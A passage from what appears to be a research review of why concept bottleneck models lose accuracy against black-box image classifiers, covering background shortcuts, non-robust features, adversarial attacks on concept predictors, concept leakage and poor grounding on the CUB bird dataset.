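One design, CCM RES, trains a CBM first and then trains a second network only on what the CBM gets wrong. If a shortcut repeats what the concepts already convey, the second network has nothing to learn from it. The second network can still learn the shortcut if it is also correlated with features the concepts miss.

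The other design, CCM EYE, gives weights $\theta_c$ to the concepts and $\theta_x$ to the features of an ordinary black box, and adds the penalty

$$\lVert\theta_x\rVert_1 + \sqrt{\lVert\theta_x\rVert_1^2 + \lVert\theta_c\rVert_2^2}$$

A single weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty if it is on a concept and 2 if it is on an image feature, so the model uses an image feature only when it improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Wang and colleagues make the penalty as strong as they can without lowering accuracy on the validation photographs significantly below the black box's.

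| Model | Noise linked to species | Clean photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| CBM | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Concepts and image features, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| CCM RES | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| CCM EYE | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The black box's accuracy fell by about 20 points on clean photographs, so it had relied heavily on the noise. But its 4.1-point lead over the CBM on noisy photographs did not require the noise, because CCM EYE was equally accurate there and lost less than a point when the noise was removed. On clean photographs, the two credible models were still 2.4 and 3.2 points more accurate than the CBM. As in the linear example, then, the image contains useful information that the CBM's concept scores miss and that is unrelated to the planted shortcut.

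This extra information may not be legitimate. Wang and colleagues describe it as unknown concepts, but the second channel can use anything in the photograph. CUB's natural backgrounds were the same in both test sets, so a network could have used them without losing accuracy on clean photographs. Wang and colleagues warn that their method can let through a shortcut that adds information beyond the concepts. A natural background that helps where the CBM gets the bird wrong would be such a shortcut. They recommend that experts inspect what the second channel has learned.

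The design of the experiment also explains much of the CBM's stability. Wang and colleagues trained its concept predictor on photographs with random noise unrelated to the species, so it could not learn the shortcut. The result shows that a CBM is robust if its concept scores are robust, but it does not show that a bottleneck makes those scores robust. In another experiment, they trained the concept predictor on biased photographs too. The credible models still did better than the others on clean photographs, except when the bias was strongest.

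### The test that would settle the question

All of these experiments add a shortcut and measure the damage when it fails. To find out whether shortcuts explain the ordinary gap, researchers would need to remove the natural background and check whether the gap shrinks. Let $A_B$ be the black box's label accuracy and $A_C$ the CBM's, and let a prime mark the accuracy after both models have been retrained and tested without backgrounds. The part of the gap that depends on the background is

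$$(A_B - A_C) - (A_B' - A_C') = (A_B - A_B') - (A_C - A_C')$$

Proving that a black box uses the background isn't enough to explain its lead over the CBM, because the CBM may use the background too. If removing backgrounds lowers both models' accuracy by 5 points, the gap stays the same. If it lowers the black box's accuracy by 5 points and the CBM's by 1, the gap shrinks by 4 points. For background use to explain the whole gap, the two models would have to be equally accurate without backgrounds.

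CUB's outlines make this test fairly easy to run. A researcher could replace every background with the same grey, then train both models on these images from the same pretrained backbone, using several seeds. Retraining is needed because a network that has only seen natural photographs may fail on a grey background just because it is unfamiliar. To check whether the images' artificial look affects the results, the researcher could also run a version with each bird pasted onto a random scene, unrelated to its species in both training and testing.

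Classifying photographs with the bird hidden would test whether the backgrounds in CUB contain information about the species. Accuracy well above the 0.5% expected from guessing would confirm that they do. The researcher would have to cover the bird with a rectangle, because a mask in the shape of the bird would reveal its silhouette. Even a positive result would not show that a black box gains more from the background than a CBM does.

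None of the experiments described above makes this comparison. Koh and colleagues came closest, as did Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou. Both removed CUB's natural backgrounds but replaced them with backgrounds that were also informative about the species. Training on a version of TravelingBirds with a random place as the background of each photograph would have made the comparison.

On AwA2, a CBM can use some of the background, because the dataset's 85 attributes include at least one habitat, "plains". Open grassland can therefore serve as evidence for a zebra through that concept. This may be one reason why the accuracy gap in percentage points is smaller on AwA2 than on CUB. To test this, a researcher could train the CBM with and without the habitat attributes, on both natural photographs and photographs without backgrounds. If the CBM benefits from using the habitat attributes, removing them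 should widen its gap with the black box more on the natural photographs.

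## Non-robust features that predict the label but that people cannot see

A black box can also gain accuracy from patterns too faint for a person to notice. Unlike a gain from the background, this gain can persist when the scenery changes, because a faint pattern in a bird's plumage might predict the species as well in a new forest as in the old one. Any accuracy the pattern adds on ordinary test photographs is real, but nobody can check a prediction that relies on it.

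### Useful and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined these features for a task with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $\varphi$ is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance 1 over the dataset. It is useful if, for some $\rho > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\cdot\varphi(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

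where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels. The feature then tends to be higher for one class than for the other. It is robustly useful if, for some $\gamma > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot\varphi(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the image and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The symbol $\inf$ means the lowest value that any allowed change can produce. A useful feature is non-robust if this worst-case average is negative, which means allowed changes can reverse its link to the label.

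Suppose that one of two equally common bird species has a brighter breast and is also very slightly brighter across 10,000 pixels scattered over its body. The table gives both measurements on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), relative to the midpoint between the species. An allowed change alters each pixel by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

| | Breast brightness | Average of 10,000 pixels |
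|---|---|---|
| Mean for each species | +0.25 and −0.25 | +0.001 and −0.001 |
| Standard deviation within a species | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Usefulness after the worst allowed change | 0.70 | −2.07 |

Either measurement alone identifies the species 84% of the time. The faint one works because random variation mostly cancels out over 10,000 pixels, leaving a difference between species of 0.002, which is too small to see. But an attacker can shift all the pixels in the same direction, and a shift of 1/255 per pixel is about twice that difference.

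Ordinary training rewards any feature that reduces the loss, whether or not people can see it. If the visible feature and the invisible pattern vary independently, a classifier that combines them is right 92% of the time, which is 8 percentage points higher than without the invisible pattern.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features, using CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. They relied on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them. The experiment had four steps:

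1. They trained an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class and changed the pixels very slightly to make the network predict that class. The network might now classify a photograph of a dog as a cat, although a person would still see a dog.
3. They labelled each changed image with its target class, so the new training set looked mislabelled.
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

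They ran the experiment once with random targets and once with a fixed rule that might, for example, label every dog "cat". The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is more surprising, because a network that learned from the visible content would label ordinary dogs as cats and score close to zero. The network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned features from the tiny changes, and those features must also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class.

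### What the replies and later tests changed

The online journal *Distill* published several replies that year. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study of the debate, even researchers who were sceptical at first replicated the findings. But the replies narrowed what the experiment proves.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that visible features explain part of the random-target result. Pushing a photograph of a dog toward "cat" can also make its visible features slightly more catlike. Random labels are otherwise unrelated to the visible content, so a network can learn from even this weak hint. A linear classifier trained on the random-target images, using only ten provably robust features, classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. When trained on the fixed-target images, it classified only 6.8% correctly,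 which is below chance. The fixed-target result is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, despite its lower accuracy.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran showed that an adversarial example can exploit quirks of a single network without involving a useful feature. He changed CIFAR-10 images so that one network would predict the target class while ten others still predicted the true one. These changes fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, while standard changes fooled a newly trained one 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment with his changes, the new network classified just 2.5% of ordinary images correctly, against 23.7% with standard changes. Even with standard changes, the new network more often followed the visible content, giving 40.4% of ordinary images the wrong class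 that the fixed rule had paired with their true class.

The original team accepted the point in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues write that they meant only to show that useful non-robust features exist and cause some adversarial examples, not that they cause all of them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps this distinction, using the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not directly use non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with each other.

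Nakkiran also considers the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on real data. One example is breast brightness plus a large multiple of the strength of some pattern that never occurs in real photographs. This feature equals breast brightness on every real bird, but an attacker can change it by adding the pattern. It therefore meets the definition even though everything useful about it is visible. The fixed-target experiment largely avoids this problem. If the changes had altered only the useless part of such features, the visible part would still have pointed to the wrong class, and the new network would have failed on ordinary images.

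In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary classification. They made images that contained only these features and trained networks on them in four ways. Three of the ways use no labels, and one of those, for example, trains the network to fill in masked parts of an image. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned. With the least favourable training method on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 31% of the accuracy with full images, compared with 79% for images that contained only robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That limitation matters less for the accuracy gap, because researchers normally train both the black box and the CBM on labels, and a feature that helps only in that setting can still raise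 test accuracy.

The effect also appears in medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of small medical images. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the new network reached 59.2% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Goh's objection applies here too, because the targets were random.

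Mouton and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy a network loses without non-robust features. They used adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it, so that it gains little from features a tiny change can reverse. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2 to 12 points across the five datasets, including a drop from 88.6% to 76.1% on PathMNIST. On corrupted PathMNIST images, such as blurred or noisy ones, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 45.8%. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou found a similar result on corrupted bird photographs, where the black box lost most of its lead over the plain CBMs.

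A loss of 2 to 12 points would be enough to account for the gaps that Koh and colleagues found on CUB. But adversarial training also makes a network harder to train, so some of the loss may be unrelated to non-robust features. These features can also cause mistakes. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' errors to non-robust features. The paper selected the images for this difference, however, so they do not show that the features reduce accuracy overall.

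### Why a bottleneck might leave these features out

A concept list written by people cannot include a pattern that nobody can see. In the two-species example, the list could include "bright breast" but not the pattern across 10,000 pixels. If the concept score measured only the brightness of the breast, the CBM would be right 84% of the time and the black box 92%. The CBM would lose those 8 points because its bottleneck was faithful, meaning that each score reflected only what its name describes. Adding concepts to the list could not recover them, though it could recover points lost because the list had left out tail length.

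Ilyas and colleagues similarly argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its predictions can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

### The concept predictor works from the same pixels

The argument depends on faithful concept scores, which a CBM's training does not guarantee. The concept predictor is a deep network, usually with the same backbone as the black box, and it can use any feature that reduces the concept loss, including features that people cannot see.

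Class-level labels make this especially easy. In the example, every photograph of the brighter species has the label "bright breast", so predicting the concept is the same task as predicting the species. The best concept predictor uses both the breast and the faint pattern and is right 92% of the time, the same as the black box. The gap disappears even though the list contains only one concept, which anyone can understand. The same applies to CUB, where no two species have identical concept labels, so a pattern that separates two species also helps to predict at least one concept.

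Sharing concepts across species may weaken the effect. If 20 species share a concept, a pattern found in only one of them is only weakly correlated with that concept, and the same is true of a background typical of one species. A CBM might therefore use fewer non-robust features than a black box, but still use some.

### Attacks on concept predictors

*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) showed that altering an image's pixels can change the concepts a CBM predicts without changing the predicted class. A user would then see the right species supported by the wrong attributes. The researchers attacked models trained on CUB, on the knee x-rays and on ConceptMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 12 concepts, ten of which name the digit. For each dataset they drew 500 random test images and skipped those that the model misclassified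 or whose concepts it predicted poorly.

One of their attacks tries to erase concepts that the model has marked as present. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. On the x-rays, where concepts have graded values, an attempt succeeds if it changes a value by more than a set threshold.

| Model | ConceptMNIST | CUB | Knee x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential CBM | 44% | 56% | 54% |
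| Joint CBM with adversarial training | 22% | 32% | 5% |

A control attack that ignored the concept scores erased only 1% of concepts on CUB, so the changes had to target the concepts to work. Another attack added false concepts to the joint model's descriptions of birds. For every three concepts the model had originally marked as present, the attack added about one false one, and 92% of the original concepts remained.

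Sinha and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, which is doubtful for CUB. They let each pixel change by up to 0.2 on a stated scale from 0 to 1, more than six times the 8/255 that Nakkiran allowed in the experiments above. But their limit for the digits is 30, which cannot be on the same scale, so the size of the changes is unclear.

Even invisible changes would show only that the concept scores are sensitive to faint patterns, not that the model relies on them for its accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues draw this distinction for classifiers in general, and Nakkiran made a network misclassify images by changing them in ways that involved no feature useful on ordinary images.

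A more direct test would adapt the fixed-target experiment to concepts. A researcher would alter each bird photograph until the concept predictor gave it another species' concept list, and label it with that list. If a new concept predictor trained on the altered photographs did well on unaltered ones, the photographs would have to contain non-robust features that help predict concepts.

Sinha and colleagues' defence against the attacks provides better evidence that the model relies on non-robust features. They trained the joint CBM on images altered to cause concept errors. On CUB this halved the success rate of the erasure attack, but the share of birds misclassified rose from 19% to 27%, and the concept error from 13% to 19%. The 8-point rise in misclassification is larger than any gap between Koh and colleagues' CBMs and their black box, although Sinha and colleagues describe the errors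 with and without the defence as similar.

One would expect this loss if the ordinary CBM had been using non-robust features to predict its concepts. Adversarial training with such a high limit may also have suppressed visible details, such as faint streaks on a breast. The joint model gave each concept a weight of only 0.001 in its training loss, a tenth of what Koh and colleagues used, so its concept scores were freer to represent something other than the named concepts.

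*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) studies a related type of concept model. It found that an attack on one attribute also lowers accuracy on others, and that adversarial training reduces this effect. The attribute predictions apparently share features instead of each depending on its own part of the object.

If a bottleneck filtered out non-robust features, a CBM should be harder to fool than a black box, but findings conflict on whether it is. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Rasheed and colleagues in which CBMs, especially sequential ones, were more accurate than end-to-end models under weak to moderate attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests on CUB, a CBM with 15 concepts changed its prediction more often than a black box with the same backbone at every attack strength they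 tried. Only one of these differences remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

Zhang and colleagues changed the inputs and concept values of an image generator instead of altering pixels directly. These changes can affect a bird's visible attributes, so the results provide little evidence about patterns that people cannot see. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) is even less relevant, because it attacks the concept values themselves and therefore tests only the class predictor.

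### Comparing the gap after adversarial training

To measure the part of the accuracy gap that depends on non-robust features, researchers would need four models for each dataset: a black box and a CBM with ordinary training, and the same two with adversarial training. They would test all four on unaltered photographs. As in the test for backgrounds, that part of the gap is roughly the accuracy the black box loses through adversarial training minus the accuracy the CBM loses.

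A brief search found no study that reports all four accuracies. Sinha and colleagues come closest, but they did not adversarially train a black box or use AwA2. Their result on CUB suggests that the joint CBM loses about 8 points. For non-robust features to explain the whole gap, a black box under the same conditions would have to lose those 8 points plus the gap. With the 2.4-point gap that Koh and colleagues found for joint training, the total would be about 10.4 points, which is within the range that Mouton and colleagues observed on medical images.

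Both models should be trained against attacks on the class prediction, with the same limit on pixel changes. Attacking all 112 concepts instead would push the CBM to protect concepts that make no difference to the species prediction. The researchers should also try several limits, including some too low for a person to see any change. Under a high limit, an attack can remove streaks that a birdwatcher could name, and the test would then wrongly count them as non-robust features.

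Pretraining also complicates the comparison, because an ordinary ImageNet backbone already contains non-robust features. Mouton and colleagues avoided pretrained weights for a similar reason, but training from scratch is unattractive on CUB because it has too few photographs per species. The adversarially trained models could instead start from a backbone that was also adversarially pretrained.

On AwA2 the test would need many training runs because the plain CBM's accuracy gap is small. Most of the animals also differ in features that tiny pixel changes cannot remove, such as a zebra's stripes, so adversarial training should probably lower both models' accuracy less than on CUB.

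## Concept models that use shortcuts too

A bottleneck limits what the class predictor receives, but it does not control how the concept predictor computes its scores. Signals that nobody has named can therefore still reach the class prediction through leakage or poor grounding. The shortcut explanation of the accuracy gap, however, assumes that the bottleneck keeps these signals out.

Leakage means that the class predictor uses information in the concept scores, or in vectors attached to them, beyond what the concepts mean. For example, it might distinguish two yellow-breasted species by small differences in their "yellow breast" scores. Poor grounding means that the model predicts a concept from the wrong evidence. It might, for instance, recognise a goldfinch by its bill and report a yellow breast because goldfinches usually have one.

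Poor grounding and leakage need separate tests. Comparing concept scores with their labels can miss poor grounding, because a poorly grounded score can still match its label on every photograph. Leakage can go unnoticed when checking which part of the image a score comes from, since a leaky score can come from the right patch of feathers.

### How graded scores leak

An experiment with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* shows that leakage can occur even with sequential training. The task was to decide whether a digit is odd or even, and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The images included no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were always false. A class predictor given these true values could only guess, and would be right half the time. But one trained on the concept predictor's two probabilities was right 69% of the time.

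The extra accuracy came from the size of the probabilities. A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a different "is a 4" probability from one that looks nothing like a 4, so the two probabilities together show roughly where an image lies among the others. Each had a correlation of about −0.7 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that position alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

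Leakage can also make up for a concept missing from the list. In another of the paper's examples, three independent yes-or-no concepts determine the class, which is positive if at least two of them are. The researchers trained a CBM jointly on only two of the concepts. When the true values of those two agree, they determine the class. When they differ, which happens half the time, either class is equally likely. The two values should therefore give an AUC (the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.875, but the CBM reached 0.999. Its score for each listed concept also predicted the missing one with an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

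Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found similar behaviour on the knee x-rays. They trained CBMs that each used only one of the ten clinical concepts. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80 of a grade, while the joint CBMs had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. Although its bottleneck supposedly contained a single clinical finding, the best joint CBM did about as well as Koh and colleagues' black box, which had an error of 0.441.

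Sequential training caused much less leakage. Its errors ranged from 0.56 to 0.76, slightly below the errors from the true values for nine of the ten concepts and equal for the other. Joint training evidently caused most of the leakage here, even though Margeloiu and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of 1. That is a hundred times the weight that made interventions harmful in Koh and colleagues' x-ray experiment.

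Rounding every score to yes or no removes the gradations but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* reports that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a good deal about how the images are distributed.

### Measuring the extra information

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing a concept's score with its label. For concept $i$, their concepts-task leakage is

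$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\big[0,\, I(y;\hat{c}_i) - I(y;c_i)\big]}{H(y)}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class before seeing anything, which is 7.64 bits for 200 equally common species. The formula gives the fraction of that uncertainty that the score removes but the label does not.

Suppose 20 of the 200 species have a yellow breast. The label then gives 0.47 bits about the species, or 6.1% of the 7.64-bit total. If the score is also reliably higher for ten of those 20 species than for the other ten, it adds one bit on a tenth of the photographs, or 0.1 bits on average. The leakage is $0.1 / 7.64 \approx 0.013$. This is very little for one concept, but 112 concepts could each separate the species in a different way.

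Parisini and colleagues trained CBMs with different concept weights and score formats and tested whether leakage predicted trouble with interventions. They gave each model's class predictor the true concepts and measured how much less accurate it was than a predictor trained on them. On CUB, the average leakage score correlated with this shortfall at 0.72. A similar measure, of how much information one concept's score holds about other concepts, correlated at 0.67. On a set of skin images, the correlations were weaker (0.49 and 0.41).

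Raising the concept weight reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Models that used logits leaked more than those that used probabilities, which may help explain why Koh and colleagues' bird model was more accurate with logits.

The leakage measure can miss shortcuts on CUB. Suppose a network identified every species by its bill, or by the scenery, and then gave all 112 concepts their class-level labels. Its leakage would be zero, because its scores would contain exactly as much information as the labels. Parisini and colleagues treat a model with yes-or-no concepts and independent training as free of leakage by definition. With class-level labels, however, such a model's list of concepts can still identify the species, so zero leakage does not guarantee that the model used the features it lists.

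### What probes recover from the concept scores on CUB

Saralajew and colleagues tested directly whether a model's species predictions can be reconstructed from the concept scores that a user sees. They trained a joint CBM and a CEM, froze them, and fitted linear probes to their outputs. The difference between the model's own accuracy and the accuracy of a probe on its concept scores is the bypass gap:

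$$\Delta_{\text{bypass}} = A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{probe on scores}}$$

A large gap suggests that the model uses information that never appears in its scores. A CEM can do this through its concept vectors.

| Species accuracy | CEM, class-level labels | CEM, per-image labels | Joint CBM, class-level labels | Joint CBM, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own prediction | 76.9% | 67.5% | 72.6% | 58.2% |
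| Probe on concept scores | 69.7% | 52.2% | 69.0% | 57.2% |
| Probe on scores rounded to yes or no | 69.5% | 38.8% | 68.5% | 52.1% |
| Probe on concept vectors | 75.0% | 68.6% | – | – |
| Bypass gap, in points | 7.2 | 15.3 | 3.6 | 1.0 |

The CBM is a check on the method. Its class predictor receives only the concept scores, so nothing can bypass them, yet it has a gap of 3.6 points with class-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of this gap arises because the CBM's class predictor was trained together with the image network, whereas the probe was trained afterwards. They leave open whether the rest reflects a path around the concepts, but a plain CBM has no such path. A few points of the CEM's gap could therefore also arise without one.

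Comparing the two CEM probes avoids this problem, since Saralajew and colleagues fitted both after training. With class-level labels, the probe on the concept vectors is 5.3 points more accurate than the probe on the scores, and with per-image labels it is 16.3 points more accurate. The CEM's vectors therefore contain species information that its scores leave out, and more of it when the labels describe individual photographs.

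With class-level labels, rounding the scores lowered the probe's accuracy by only 0.1 points for the CEM and 0.6 for the CBM. Most of the species information in these scores must therefore come from which concepts the model marks as present, not from small differences between scores. With per-image labels, rounding lowered the probe's accuracy for the CEM by 13.4 points to 38.8%, close to the 37.5% that a classifier achieves from the workers' labels.

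Leakage through gradations thus plays only a small role in the standard CUB setup. A more important question is how the models mark the right concepts so often.

On average, the CEM's rounded list differed from the closest of the 200 species lists in 3.9 labels. Choosing the closest list still gave the right species for 70.5% of the photographs. The CEM's lists are therefore close to species descriptions but seldom exact copies, unless a few very bad lists raise the average.

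### Computing each concept from a small patch

To find out where the species information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the image could affect each concept score. They replaced the usual ResNet50 backbone with BagNet, a network in which each feature depends on a small square patch. The model compares every patch with a learned pattern for each concept and uses the best match as that concept's score. They trained these models on class-level concept labels alone, then fitted a linear probe to the frozen scores, so the species prediction depended on the image only through the concept scores.

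The table gives the results. The second column is calculated for images of 224 by 224 pixels, the size they used.

| Backbone | Share of the image behind each patch score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 2.2% | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 0.6% | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 0.2% | 76.2% | 15.9% |

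Species accuracy was 29 points lower with 33-pixel patches than with the whole image. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores comes from context outside the patch. They also note that the remaining accuracy is close to the 37.5% reference figure.

Saralajew and colleagues cropped these photographs around the bird, so most of the context outside a patch on the wing is probably the rest of the bird rather than scenery. A network that predicts wing colour from the head and tail would benefit from context as much as one that uses the water behind a duck.

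Some of the lost information was also legitimate. A 33-pixel patch may be too small to contain the shape of a wing or a pattern that runs down the breast, and no single patch shows the size of a bird. The number of wrong concepts per photograph rose from about 5 to about 11, which would reduce species accuracy even if every score had originally been fully grounded. The 29-point drop therefore reflects the loss of both shortcuts and useful evidence.

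Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the backbone may change more than the patch size, and that they did not test every combination of design choices. They present the results as evidence about the mechanism, not as an exact measure of how much each cause contributes to a model's accuracy, and they caution against applying the figures to other datasets.

Adding the class loss to the 33-pixel model avoids some of these difficulties because the patch size stays fixed. It raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The 12-point gain cannot come from a wider view, so the class loss must have put more species information into scores computed from the same patches.

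The strength of the image features may carry species information too. In a standard CBM, the score for concept $i$ is

$$s_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where $z$ is the vector of image features, $w_i$ holds the concept's weights and $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. Only the cosine measures how well the features match the concept, because a longer $z$ magnifies every score at once. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy barely changed, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy collapsed from 39.8% to 3.4%. This is weaker evidence, since the unmodified model was already much less accurate than most CBMs, and scores confined to the range from −1 to 1 may make the class predictor harder to train.

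### Concept scores that depend on the wrong part of the bird

Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a given output, gave an early hint of poor grounding. In Margeloiu and colleagues' maps for CUB, the score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and the score for "leg colour" did not depend on the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training, so the class loss cannot be the only cause. But Margeloiu and colleagues show only a few examples, and they suspect that existing saliency methods may be unsuitable for concept models.

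In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested whether CBMs predict concepts from the relevant body parts. They cropped the CUB photographs to the bird, used a saliency method to find the point that mattered most for each concept, and checked whether a 90-by-90-pixel box around that point contained the body part the concept describes. For a standard CBM, it did in 11.7% to 26.2% of cases across eight backbones.

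These scores are very low. If the images were 224 pixels wide, a common size, a box centred at random would contain a given point at most about 16% of the time, and the three transformer backbones scored below that. Saliency maps may work badly for some of these networks, but Huang and colleagues also give an example that does not depend on a map. In one photograph, a CBM gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%, and it still gave 82.7% after they removed the bird's head from the image.

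The patch-based models need no saliency method to locate the evidence, because each score comes from one known patch. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the centre of that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the relevant body part. They included only concepts that were present and correctly predicted, and only visible parts. The table gives the share of successes for the 33-pixel model.

| Part that the concept describes | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on per-image labels |
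|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. Training didn't discourage this because every photograph of a species has the same labels, so a distinctive head predicts the colour of the wings as reliably as the wings do, and perhaps more reliably if the wings are often folded or hidden. Per-image labels make the head a less reliable predictor because they vary between photographs of the same species.

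Per-image labels did not eliminate the problem. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues took concepts that apply the same description to different parts, such as a yellow crown and a yellow breast, and checked whether the chosen patch was closer to the correct part than to the other. It was closer 57% of the time with per-image labels and 52% with class-level labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

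They also blurred body parts and recorded how the scores changed. In the 33-pixel model trained on class-level labels, blurring the relevant part lowered scores by an average of 0.755 for head concepts but only 0.135 for concepts about other parts, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Blurring the relevant part lowered the CEM's concept scores by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of the image-concept pairs tested. A user comparing the scores before and after would often see almost no difference and have no way to tell why the prediction had changed.

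The drop could be small partly because the scores are probabilities, and a probability near 1 barely changes even when its logit falls a lot. But this does not explain why blurring an unrelated body part lowered the scores by 0.031, nearly as much as blurring the relevant one.

Saralajew and colleagues report two earlier masking results that agree with this. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman and colleagues (2025) masked regions of CUB photographs and tested a CEM and a probabilistic CBM. Concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 points, whether or not the masked region was relevant to the concept. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, the scores of CBMs built without human concept labels kept 87% to 90% of their value after the researchers deleted the relevant region.

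Predicting the colour of a hidden wing makes the model's explanation circular. The model recognises something distinctive about the species and infers the wing colour from it, and the wing colour then appears in the explanation as a reason for predicting that species. The inference itself is reasonable, since a birdwatcher who saw only a cardinal's head could also tell you that its wings are red.

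### Birds with one feature changed

In ordinary photographs, a yellow breast usually appears alongside the other features of a yellow-breasted species, so accuracy alone can't show whether a model used the breast itself. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) separates the attribute from the species by generating images of familiar birds with one unfamiliar attribute, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one.

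Given such requests, image generators tend to produce an ordinary Blue Jay. So Bader and colleagues generated two images together, one of the target species and one of a bird that normally has the attribute. At each step they averaged the two images wherever the generator's predictions for them were similar, and they averaged less as the images took shape. They kept the tenth of the images that scored best on an automatic check, and people then reviewed a sample. The benchmark has 38,400 images covering 33 species and 32 substituted attributes.

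They tested whether models trained on CUB detected the new attribute and whether the models stopped predicting the old one. The last column below is the average of the two published figures.

| Model | Detected the new attribute | Did not report the old attribute | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, class-level labels | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Joint CBM, class-level labels | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44.2% |
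| CEM | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66.5% |
| Independent CBM, per-image labels | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53.2% |
| Joint CBM, per-image labels | 27.1% | 67.1% | 47.1% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

Bader and colleagues emphasise that every model detected the new attribute less often than the 50% expected from random answers. That comparison is too harsh, because a model that always answers "absent" would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. They mention the models' tendency to answer "absent". One model, which used a separate network for each concept, detected only 0.4% of the new attributes and never reported an old one. Averaging the two columns corrects for this tendency, since a model that always gives the same answer then scores 50%.

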